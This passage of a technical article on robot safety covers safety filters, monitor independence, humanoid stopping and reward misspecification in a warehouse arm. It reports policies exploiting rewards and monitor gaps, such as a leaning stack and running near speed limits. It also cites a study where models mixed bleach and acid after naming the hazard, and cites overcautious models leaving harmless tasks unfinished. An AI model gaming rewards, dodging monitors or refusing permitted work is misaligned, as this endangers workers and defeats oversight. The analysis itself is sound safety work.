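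Better perception would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In one of the six patterns, the complete system collided in 22.4% of attempts, and it still collided in 18.4% when the simulator gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter only approximates how the arm's links will move, and it leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. When it finds no safe command, it executes the policy's original command. A safety function should do the opposite, so Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

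Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and anything it is holding. Their filter divides the space around the robot into small cells, marks those that contain something, and calculates a barrier function from this map. It avoids every occupied cell, so it doesn't have to identify the most dangerous object.

In 1,600 simulated attempts, the policy avoided collisions 23.1% of the time without the filter and 91.2% with it. Task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, although it fell on tasks with varied target objects. When the filter ignored the object in the gripper, the policy avoided collisions only 76.7% of the time. The box-stacking arm would have the same problem if a filter protected the gripper but not the corners of the box.

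Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the sensors never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator. They also ran the filter on a real arm that put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The barrier function stayed positive throughout the trial they show. The software has to remove the banana from the map before the robot can touch it. It does this using a box that an object detector draws around the banana, so it might also remove a hand inside that box.

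Dividing the collision rate without a filter by the rate with one gives a rough equivalent of the risk reduction factor.

| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulation, any disturbance | 65.6% | 27.3% | 2.4 |
| Agarwal, simulation, contact only | 53.9% | 13.2% | 4.1 |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 3.7 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% | 8.8% | 8.7 |

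Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a risk reduction factor of at least 10. The best result falls short of that, even though it comes from a simulator with noiseless sensors. The comparison is loose, because these tests used deliberately cluttered scenes and counted light contact with objects, not injuries to people, and the two teams used different test procedures. These filters make a policy much less likely to knock things over, but they don't yet replace a protective stop.

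### What independence requires

A monitor protects people from a bad policy only if it keeps working whatever goes wrong with the policy. *Certified Control* requires the monitor to be suitably isolated from the main controller and its check to be sufficient to ensure safety.

The monitor needs its own computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the policy and the monitor share a computer, a crash can disable both, and a policy that uses too much processor time could delay the monitor's checks. If the interval between checks on the carriage grew from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, the monitor would need to act at 0.94 m but would still be set to act at 0.64 m.

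A voltage dip on a shared power supply could freeze the monitor while the drives continue with the last command they received. The monitor should have its own supply and send the drives a continuous "clear" signal, as the light curtain does, so that the carriage stops if the monitor fails.

The monitor's specification should be independent too. If an engineer sets the monitor's speed limit at the highest speed the policy reached in training, and the policy learned to drive dangerously fast, the monitor will allow that dangerous speed. The engineer should derive the limit from the hazard analysis, and preferably should not be the person who wrote the reward, since someone who forgot about people when writing the reward may forget about them again when setting the limit. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends using different teams, problem formulations, hardware and sensors for redundant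 AI components. If the monitor uses AI, designers have to consider how independent it is from the main system.

The fallback also has to be dependable, so engineers usually verify it beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification, even when the fallback is a neural network.

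### Shared perception

Sensors are the hardest part to separate because a policy and its monitor often need the same information. Heydari Shahna and Mattila's monitor and fallback controller both use the measured wheel speed. Suppose a calibration error made the readings 15% too low. At 0.15 m/s, the monitor would measure an error of 0.0225 m/s and switch to the fallback. The fallback would then speed up the machine until the reading matched the target speed, and the machine would travel about 18% too fast with no measured error.

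The carriage's override distance of 0.64 m is reliable only if the camera measures distance accurately. If the camera overestimates the distance by 0.3 m, the carriage can pass a check at an apparent 0.65 m, when the obstacle is actually 0.35 m away, and hit it at 1.3 m/s. Engineers can add the largest possible error to the override distance if they know it, but this doesn't help if the camera misses the obstacle altogether.

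How much a shared camera matters depends on why the policy is dangerous. Suppose the camera misses one person in 1,000, and a separate laser scanner independently misses one in 1,000.

| Why the policy drives at people | Monitor uses the same camera | Monitor uses the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| It avoids everyone it sees, but the camera misses some people | 1 collision in 1,000 encounters | 1 in 1,000,000 |
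| It sees people but has no reason to avoid them | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the first row, the policy is dangerous only when the camera has missed somebody, so a monitor using the same camera can't help. In the second row, the objective is wrong but the camera usually works, so the monitor prevents 999 collisions in 1,000 with either sensor. A monitor with shared perception can therefore still protect against a misspecified objective, unless training leads the policy into places where the camera works poorly.

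The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) shares more than a camera with the VLA policy. It also uses the policy's attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence the policy's output. This saves computation, but the filter may also miss objects that the policy overlooks. Other filters are learned models themselves. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains one that needs only camera images, with no separate estimate of where obstacles are. The filter improved collision avoidance for several navigation policies, but it doesn't produce a distance estimate that an engineer could check. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that changing the safety rule usually requires redesigning or retraining such a filter. On the carriage, it only requires changing a number.

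Comparing independent measurements can reveal some sensor errors. ASTM assigns this task to the input manager, which checks whether the readings fit a known model of the system's behavior. If the carriage's wheel sensor shows 1.5 m/s but the scanner shows the distance to a fixed obstacle shrinking by 0.25 m every 0.1 seconds, or 2.5 m/s, at least one of them is wrong. The monitor can apply the brakes without identifying which one.

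## Machines for which stopping is not safe

Cutting the power to the box-stacking arm makes it safer. Springs then clamp its joints, and it can hold its position for a week without electricity or a working computer. A machine is fail-passive if it can reach and keep its safe state without power or computation. Ding and colleagues point out that ISO 13849-1 and the stop categories of IEC 60204-1 assume machines are fail-passive.

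Some machines become dangerous when they stop or lose power. A walking robot that loses power falls over. A drone that loses power while hovering at 10 m hits the ground at about 14 m/s. A car that brakes to a standstill in the middle lane of a motorway can be hit by the traffic behind it. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the current stops.

Held loads are often the easiest to make safe, because a permanent magnet or a spring-closed gripper holds without power. A walking robot could have a wide wheeled base instead of legs. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots with wheels. Wheels help only if the base stays upright without active balancing, which some wheeled robots also need.

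If no such redesign is possible, the machine's only safe state is an active one, which lasts only while a working controller maintains it. For a walking robot, that state is usually standing still.

A fall can be much more violent than the collisions that power and force limiting allows. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and weight as 66 kg. If it tipped over like a rigid pole, it would release about 530 joules, and its head would reach the floor at almost 7 m/s, whereas the speed limit for an empty gripper hitting someone's chest was 0.54 m/s. A robot whose knees buckled would probably land less hard, but it could still trap a person underneath.

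### The controller returns to the safety argument

The safety functions of the box-stacking arm can stop it without relying on its policy. In a walking robot, the software that keeps the robot upright also has to carry out the stop, so the stop fails if that software fails.

The balancing controller also has to keep working after the robot stops. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, the robot has a 1 in 6,000 chance of falling during a ten-minute stop. That failure rate, 10⁻³ per hour, is 1,000 times the highest that performance level d allows.

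Testing alone could hardly show that a balancing controller reaches level d. To be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a failure. According to Claims Journal, Agility Robotics' humanoids have logged more than 65,000 hours at work. Even if none of them had ever fallen, that record would show only that the rate is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a bound 46 times the limit for level d.

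A designer can still separate the balancing controller from the policy that decides where the robot walks and what it picks up. The safety argument must then cover the balancing controller, but it can leave out the task policy only if that policy can't put the robot in a position from which it can't stop.

### A certified chain around a walking robot

Ding and colleagues at Siemens used conventional safety equipment to find where certification fails. Their robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid whose stopping times appeared earlier, worked in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. Engineers can use established methods to rate everything from the curtain to the safety controller's output.

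In the Siemens emergency stop described earlier, two contactors with a known failure rate cut the power. The G1 has no contactors at that stage. Instead, the stop command travels by radio to a program on the robot's onboard computer, which is not safety-rated. That program sends a halt command to the manufacturer's walking controller. Nobody has established a failure rate for this last stage, so the whole safety function cannot be assigned a PFH or a performance level, however reliable the light curtain is.

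The halt doesn't fit the stop categories well either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends by removing power, and the G1 needs power to stay standing. Category 2 leaves the power on, but it protects against unexpected movement by cutting the torque, which would make the robot fall.

The G1 stopped without falling in all twelve communication-loss trials described earlier. The whole chain takes at most about 1.12 seconds with the radio's normal delay, or 1.27 seconds if the link stays silent until its timer runs out.

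This table shows the effect on the separation distance if a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot walks towards the person at 0.5 m/s, slowing at a constant rate once it begins to stop. It leaves out the allowance for reaching through the curtain.

| Assumption | Total time (s) | Person moves (m) | Robot moves (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time for every stage | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
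| Longest times, radio delay of 39 ms | 1.12 | 1.79 | 0.31 | 2.10 |
| Longest times, radio silence of 192 ms | 1.27 | 2.04 | 0.39 | 2.42 |

The engineer has to use the last row, because the system tolerates that much silence. This adds 32 cm, and the resulting distance is well over the cell's 1.5 m width. Even this distance isn't certified, because most of it depends on how long the walking controller takes to stop. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how the stopping distance grows with walking speed.

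### Why a harder stop can cause a fall

Stronger brakes make the box-stacking arm's stop shorter and safer. But a walking robot can brake only by pushing against the ground with its feet, and it tips over if it brakes too hard.

A simple model treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height h above the ground. If the foot presses on the ground at a point a distance d ahead of the mass, the robot slows at a rate of gd/h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It comes to rest directly above that point if its speed is

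v = d√(g/h).

Suppose the robot's center of mass is 0.9 m above the ground and its toes are 12 cm ahead of that point. The robot can then decelerate at no more than 1.3 m/s², and it can stop without another step only from speeds up to 0.40 m/s. To stop from 1 m/s, it has to put a foot 30 cm ahead of its center of mass, at what robotics researchers call the capture point.

The time a stop takes therefore depends on the phase of the step. If both feet are on the ground, the front foot may already be far enough forward for the robot to stop. Ding and colleagues explain that if one foot is in the air, the robot generally can't freeze and has to complete the step first. The separation distance has to allow for a stop command that arrives when stopping takes longest.

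The load also affects whether the robot can stop safely. If a 66 kg robot holds a 15 kg box 40 cm in front of it without leaning back, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 7 cm. That leaves less than 5 cm to the toes, and the highest speed from which the robot can stop without a step falls to 0.15 m/s. Rewarding a task policy for boxes per hour encourages it to carry heavy boxes quickly, which could make a stop impossible without altering the balancing controller or any safety function.

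Ding and colleagues recommend keeping walking speed within the range from which the robot can recover its balance. This limit is harder to enforce than an arm's speed limit, because a drive that cuts torque when a leg joint moves too fast could make the robot fall. The limit therefore has to apply to the commands sent to the balancing controller, and the controller has to follow them.

### Predicting whether the robot can stop

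Another approach is to check continuously whether the robot could still stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as stoppable if a fixed fallback controller would, with at least a chosen probability, bring the robot from that state to a stable standing posture without a fall or collision. A monitor that predicts the robot will leave this set of states can trigger the fallback early. Stoppable states resemble the recoverable states of the Simplex architecture, but with a probability of recovery instead of a guarantee.

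Their G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. The researchers recorded the robot's states during the task, recreated them in a simulator and ran the fallback from each. They trained a neural network on the results to estimate the fallback's probability of success. Most states are easy to classify, so their method samples more densely where the network makes mistakes. With 7,339 samples, the network identified 87.9% of unstoppable states, compared with 89.2% with 12,564 evenly spaced samples.

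The results below come from separate experiments.

| Test | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, balanced setting | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, default friction | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Simulation, higher friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Five new runs on the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor would interrupt the robot in 38% of the states from which it could have stopped safely. Higher friction made the monitor miss twice as many of the states from which the robot could not stop safely. Sun and colleagues explain that the robot's feet normally slip a little, but with higher friction they grip the floor, so the robot tips over their edges when it brakes hard.

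The test on the real robot is weaker than it sounds, because the simulator still determined which recorded states were stoppable. The results also show less about falls than about collisions, because in most of the unstoppable states the robot's legs stayed still and its upper body hit something during the stop. The fallback controller had no information about the conveyor.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising over 99% of unstoppable states satisfies the risk reduction requirements of SIL 2. Missing 0.6% of these states corresponds to a PFD of 0.006, which is within the SIL 2 band. But the PFD bands apply only to functions with at most one demand a year, and this robot approached unstoppable states whenever it picked something up or put it down. If the monitor faced one such state an hour, it would miss one about every 160 hours. A miss would hurt someone only if a stop also became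 necessary at that moment, but SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in 114 years.

The percentage also isn't a failure rate as the standards define it, because it counts wrong answers on a particular set of simulated states and changes with the floor. A network that misjudges slippery or sticky floors will do so every time, which makes this a systematic failure. The percentage doesn't include faults in the computer or the fallback controller either. The Siemens study, which shares three authors with the paper, concludes more cautiously that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but can't by itself supply a certifiable PFH, and this is the better reading of the results.

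### Humanoids at work without a standard of their own

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier version of the company's humanoid, Digit, had an external safety controller and fell if communication with that controller failed. Treating a missing signal as a command to stop protects people near a robot arm, but it created a new hazard for Digit.

Agility Robotics then put a safety controller on the robot itself and added a category 1 stop. The company says the controller's safety functions meet performance level d. A controller at that level can send a stop command very reliably, but its rating doesn't show how reliably the legs carry it out. Agility concluded that these measures couldn't guarantee people's safety, and kept the robots it deployed behind physical barriers.

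A barrier must either withstand a falling robot or stand far enough away that the robot can't reach it. Without a barrier, people have to stay out of a fall zone that extends at least as far as the robot is tall. For an average humanoid with the G1's slowest stop, adding its height of 1.63 m to the 2.42 m in the table gives about 4 m. Few warehouses could spare that much floor around every robot.

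In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot it designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, says customers can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs its own walls. That is a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers, but it doesn't show that the robots are safe without them.

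No published standard specifies what evidence from manufacturers would be enough. BSI, the British standards body, attributes this gap to the limited scope of three existing standards. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial workplaces. A revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has reached the approval phase.

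ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is the future standard for industrial humanoids. It is at the committee draft stage, so experts are still commenting on it. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots can have legs or wheels, but the draft excludes road vehicles, aircraft and use in places open to the public. A second part will cover integrating the robots into workplaces.

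*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, says development began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That leaves room for learned balancing controllers, but someone will still have to decide how a manufacturer proves that such a controller is dependable. Prather and Keller call stability the "critical bottleneck" and want performance measures and safety tests for it.

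Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to produce these standards by 2028, covering safety as well as testing, components and applications. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Robots shipped in 2026 will be about two years old when the international standard appears, on Novanta's timeline.

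### What automated cars do instead

In automated driving, the minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. The usual example, which Sun and colleagues also give, is a car pulled over at the roadside. The term implies that some risk remains and that the best available place to stop depends on the surroundings. A hard shoulder is better than a traffic lane, but a tunnel may not have a shoulder.

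Reaching this condition takes longer than an emergency stop. From 30 m/s, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in its lane after 4.3 seconds and 64 m. If it slows at 2 m/s² while moving to the shoulder, it needs 15 seconds and 225 m. Throughout, it has to steer, brake and detect traffic in the next lane, so those functions must survive whatever fault made the car pull over. If the fault is a driving policy with a wrong objective, a separate controller has to take over, and its own perception must be good enough to find a safe place to stop.

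Sun and colleagues borrow the term for their G1 and define its minimum risk condition as standing upright with both feet on the ground. The comparison with a car is imperfect because the G1 needs a working controller for as long as it stands. A car needs one only until it has parked with its handbrake on, when it becomes fail-passive.

A robot that sits down before its power goes off is closer to the parked car. If its balancing controller fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure is about 1 in 1.2 million during a three-second descent, compared with 1 in 6,000 during ten minutes of standing. The real advantage is probably smaller, because sitting down with a heavy box is harder than standing still, and the robot also needs a clear space to sit down in.

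## Which harms from a wrong objective are caught

The box-stacking arm is a favourable case for conventional safety functions because stopping it is safe. But a safety function acts only when something it measures crosses a limit, and an arm rewarded for boxes per hour can injure people while every measured quantity stays within its limits.

| Kind of harm | Example in the warehouse | What the safety functions do |
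|---|---|---|
| Visible as speed, force or position | The arm swings towards someone who has walked in | Stop the arm or limit the force of the blow |
| Inside the permitted limits | A leaning stack falls on someone an hour later | Nothing |
| Slow or cumulative | Workers strain their backs keeping up with the arm | Nothing |
| Due to a wrong safety requirement | The arm moves too fast for people's safety, but stays below a speed limit that is itself too high | What the engineer specified, which is not enough |

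These groups overlap. The leaning stack also involves a wrong requirement if the engineer could have been expected to set a limit on the lean.

### Harms that cross a limit

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states. Speed limits, separation distances and end stops do this whatever the policy's objective.

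*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a test with an undertrained driving policy. In 30-second runs of four traffic scenarios, the policy alone caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions, and with the filter it caused none. Five runs per scenario are too few to establish a failure rate. But the filter corrects the vehicle's motion, so it works the same way whether a bad command comes from too little training or from a wrong reward.

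### Harms inside the limits

Suppose the boxes are 40 cm wide and 30 cm tall. To save time, the policy lets go of each box slightly early, so each lands 5.5 cm further to the left than the one below. Once seven boxes are on the stack, the centre of mass of the upper six is 19.25 cm from the middle of the bottom box, only 0.75 cm inside its edge. The stack stays up, and the policy is rewarded for seven boxes.

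A tilt of half a degree would topple the stack, and a pallet truck on an uneven floor could easily tilt it that far. The base of the top box is 1.8 m above the bottom of the stack, so the box releases about 265 J if it falls that far. The empty arm has only 2.2 J of kinetic energy at the speed limit for hitting someone's chest. Yet every movement that built the stack was slow enough, gentle enough and within the permitted space.

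ISO 12100's definition of harm does not include damage to goods, but damaged goods can injure people later. If the arm crushes a carton of drain cleaner, for example, the leak could burn the worker who picks it up.

A robot that handles chemicals can also put the wrong substance in the wrong container. Pouring bleach into acid takes the same speed, force and position as pouring water into a glass, so a limit on any of these could not block one without blocking the other. To prevent the harm, the system has to recognise the substances and predict what will happen if the robot combines them.

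### Do robot models recognise such hazards?

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action policies on pairs of tasks that need the same kind of movement in the same scene, but only one task in each pair is dangerous. An example is putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The researchers trained four policies on 1,000 demonstrations of ten harmless tasks, then tested them on the dangerous versions as well.

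As the policies got better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, the strongest policy, π0, completed 36% of harmless attempts and 33% of dangerous ones in simulation. In 61% of dangerous attempts it reached the point where harm was imminent, so clumsiness accounted for many of its failures to cause harm.

On a real arm, with 100 attempts per instruction, π0 completed 46.0% of harmless attempts and 39.6% of dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby (a soft mannequin), it succeeded in 89% of harmless attempts and 82% of dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that π0 carries out dangerous instructions because imitation training teaches a policy to reproduce movements but not to judge whether an instruction is permissible.

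They then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot turned back before doing any damage. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell to 2 in 500, while π0 completed about as many harmless tasks as before. In simulation, it still completed 4% of dangerous attempts, mostly in pairs whose two versions were hard to tell apart. The method is promising for hazards that people have anticipated and demonstrated, but we can't tell from five hazards on a real arm how π0 would handle an unfamiliar one.

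Recognising a hazard doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six general-purpose vision-language models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction sounded harmless but the scene contained a hazard. In one task, an operator asked the robot to make up a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contained bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine gas when mixed. The models received the same information in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm.

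They chose the dangerous action in 14% of attempts in chat and 47% when controlling the arm. The rate rose in all eleven tasks, but the whole increase came from the three models with downloadable weights:

| Model | Dangerous actions in chat | Dangerous actions with the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% across the six settings, and two GPT-6 models never exceeded 10%. The GPT models were also overcautious, leaving 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished in the settings with continuous control.

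In 73% of the dangerous attempts, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. In the buffer task, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that chlorine gas was "a genuine hazard worth flagging", then poured anyway and mentioned the gas in its report. In 41% of all dangerous attempts, the model refused at first but gave way when the operator insisted. Most of these reversals followed a simple reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard.

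The differences between individual models are tentative because the test covered eleven tasks and one simulated arm. The difference between how models behave in chat and how they behave when controlling the arm is better supported, so a warehouse can't rely on a model's chat answers as evidence of what it will do with an arm.

### Harms without a moment of danger

Suppose four people lift boxes onto the conveyor by hand, and the arm never comes near them. When the arm works carefully, it takes 600 boxes an hour, so each person lifts 150 an hour, or 18 tonnes in an eight-hour shift. In the fast style it takes 800 boxes an hour, which raises the load to 24 tonnes per person per shift.

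A safety function responds to an event, so it can't catch a back injury that develops over months. Designers still have to consider such injuries. The EU's machinery regulation requires them to avoid letting the machine set people's work rate, but this requirement applies to the design rather than to a safety function. An assessor might approve the cell at 600 boxes an hour, and the controller's next round of training could then raise the pace without triggering a safety stop.

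### When the safety requirement is wrong

*Out of control* (2003), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed the 34 control-system incidents mentioned earlier and found that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* adds that about three fifths of the failures were built in before operation began.

The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, although HSE maintains that its findings still apply. Probably none of the incidents involved a learned controller of the kind discussed here. HSE also presents them as case studies of preventable defects, so the selection may have favoured incidents with obvious specification mistakes. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 29% to 61%. The analysis supports the claim that wrong specifications are common, but it does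 not establish a precise rate.

O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control* describes a typical mistake. A plant relied on its water supply for firefighting, and an alarm sounded if the pressure fell, so that staff could provide another supply. Someone accidentally shut off the supply, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

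Rewards go wrong in the same way. In the box-stacking cell, the reward uses a box at rest on the stack as a proxy for a well-stacked box, just as pressure was a proxy for available water. If the engineer also designs a monitor to check that each box is at rest, the reward and the monitor have the same flaw, and the leaning stack passes both checks.

### Why a fast policy works close to the limits

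Suppose each box takes 2 seconds to grip and release, plus 4 metres of travel at speed v. The time per box is then

t = 4/v + 2 seconds.

At 1 m/s this gives the careful style's 6 seconds. More speed always means more boxes, so the policy earns the most reward by running as close to the limit as it can without causing too many stops.

How close the arm's target speed is to the limit depends on how long a stop interrupts training. Suppose the drives stop the arm when it exceeds 2 m/s, and its peak speed varies around the target with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. After a stop in the warehouse, someone has to spend 2 minutes checking and resetting the cell, whereas in the simulator the arm restarts after 1 second.

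| Target speed (m/s) | Stops per 10,000 boxes | Boxes an hour in the simulator | Boxes an hour in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | Fewer than 0.1 | 877 | 877 |
| 1.92 | 0.3 | 882 | 881 |
| 1.94 | 13 | 886 | 852 |
| 1.95 | 62 | 887 | 751 |
| 1.96 | 228 | 886 | 532 |

Training in this simulator favours 1.95 m/s. In the warehouse, that speed would cause nearly five stops an hour.

As the earlier example of the fast gripper showed, training can also concentrate a policy's behaviour where a monitor is weak.

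### Training with a safety filter

Engineers can also train a policy together with the filter that will correct its commands. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not reduce performance. Let V* be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn without ever entering a forbidden state. If training finds a policy within ε of the best possible score with the filter in place, that policy and filter together earn at least

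V* − ε.

The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if the action could make a later failure unavoidable. It also assumes that training starts from safe states and that the environment stays the same.

In one experiment, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. This reward favoured driving towards the wall. A filter allowed an action only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. With the filter, the car never crossed the wall in five rounds of training, and it ended up with a higher score than a car trained without one.

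The theorem holds for any bounded reward, including a wrong one. With a perfect collision filter and a reward for boxes per hour, training could therefore produce a controller that stacks boxes as fast as possible without collisions but leaves the stack leaning.

A policy can also come to depend on its filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated drone along a figure-eight path. The reward was highest on the path, but the permitted space was 5% smaller than the path, so the reward favored going out of bounds. Some policies trained without a filter. Others trained with one, started from safe states and lost reward in proportion to the size of the filter's corrections. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points, with the filter on and off. The highest possible score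 was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy with a penalty weight of 1 had the best score with the filter on, but scored only 31 with it off, because it had learned to rely on the filter to keep the drone within bounds. A weight of 10 removed this dependence on average, although the results without the filter varied widely. No policy broke the limits during testing with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, including those with the heaviest penalties.

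In older experiments, agents trained with a shield showed a similar dependence on it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents played a game in which two snakes compete for apples. All the agents performed about equally well with the shield on, but the agent that had trained without a shield did best when it was off. A penalty of 100 points for each blocked action didn't close the gap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield less and less often towards the end of training, so that the agent experiences the consequences of its own unsafe actions.

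Leaving the filter out of training isn't a reliable remedy either. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained without a shield earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

Some researchers accept the dependence and always keep the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, because the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions.

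*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy in simulation with both a safety filter and a safety reward, then runs it without the filter. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Running without the filter saves computing time on the robot but removes the independent monitor, so people's safety again depends on what the policy has learned.

### Why people disable safeguards

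At 1.95 m/s, the box-stacking arm delivers 751 boxes an hour with the speed monitor and would deliver 889 without it. A supervisor who bypasses the monitor immediately gains 18% in output, and on most days nobody gets hurt. The same incentive exists for the drone that trained without a filter, since switching the filter off raised its score by 11%.

People often bypass protective devices on conventional machines, so an engineer shouldn't treat bypassing as a rare event. In 2006, HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated from a survey that people disabled about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. This figure depends on what respondents knew and were willing to report, and it doesn't predict the rate for learned controllers. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocked guards, has designers look for incentives to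 defeat a guard and reduce them.

Bypassing a filter is more dangerous when the policy depends on it. A policy that has always trained with a filter may behave far worse without it than anything staff have seen, as the drone's drop from 214 to 31 suggests. The warehouse's records would not show this, because they describe the policy and filter together.

### Adding more safety functions

Ordinary limits that require no knowledge of the policy can guard against many of the missed harms, once somebody has thought of those harms. In the leaning stack, the top box sticks out 33 cm beyond the bottom one, so a light beam along the edge of the pallet would detect it. If a limit kept each box within 2 cm of alignment with the one below, the stack could tilt by about 8 degrees before it fell. A cap on the conveyor's speed would protect the people who load it.

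Hazards that depend on meaning are harder to turn into limits. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each pour against the laboratory's records. This could work where every vessel has a tracking number, but a kitchen has no such records.

Another method turns a model's judgement about a scene into zones that a filter keeps the robot out of. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) identifies weaknesses in two earlier versions. One used only a list of object labels, so it missed any context the labels left out. The other produced the same zones whatever the robot was doing, although a candle is more hazardous when the robot is carrying paper than when it is carrying a metal pan.

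Early results for such safeguards are encouraging but fall well short of what a safety function needs. *LEASH* (2026) reports that its safeguard reduced unsafe behaviour for every model tested without reducing task success, on a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical robot. Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model judge whether each task was dangerous. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, it recognised 77% of dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, but it missed every hazard to property.

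Missing 23% of dangerous tasks corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 4, and SIL 1 requires at least 10. If the model judged every box separately, a 10% false-alarm rate would also stop an arm handling 600 boxes an hour about 60 times an hour, and staff would soon switch the model off.

### Penalising stops and corrections

If the simulator counted each stop as 2 minutes of lost time, training would favour 1.92 m/s instead of 1.95. The arm would then deliver 881 boxes an hour and stop about once every 36 hours. This would remove most of the incentive to bypass the monitor, because doing so would gain almost nothing. Fewer demands on the monitor also mean fewer chances for someone to be hurt because of a gap in its coverage, provided the policy really does behave more safely.

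A policy can't learn from penalties to avoid harms that the monitor doesn't detect. The leaning stack causes no stop, so the policy gets no penalty for it. A policy can also avoid penalties by shifting towards behaviour that the monitor doesn't detect, and the falling number of stops can then be mistaken for progress. An engineer who uses penalties therefore needs some other measure of safety, such as regular checks of finished stacks.

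Finally, a penalty is part of the reward, so it protects people only as far as training succeeds. Even the drone policies with the heaviest penalties broke the limits without the filter. Penalties can reduce the demands on a safety function, but they can't replace it.

### Looking for missing requirements with STPA

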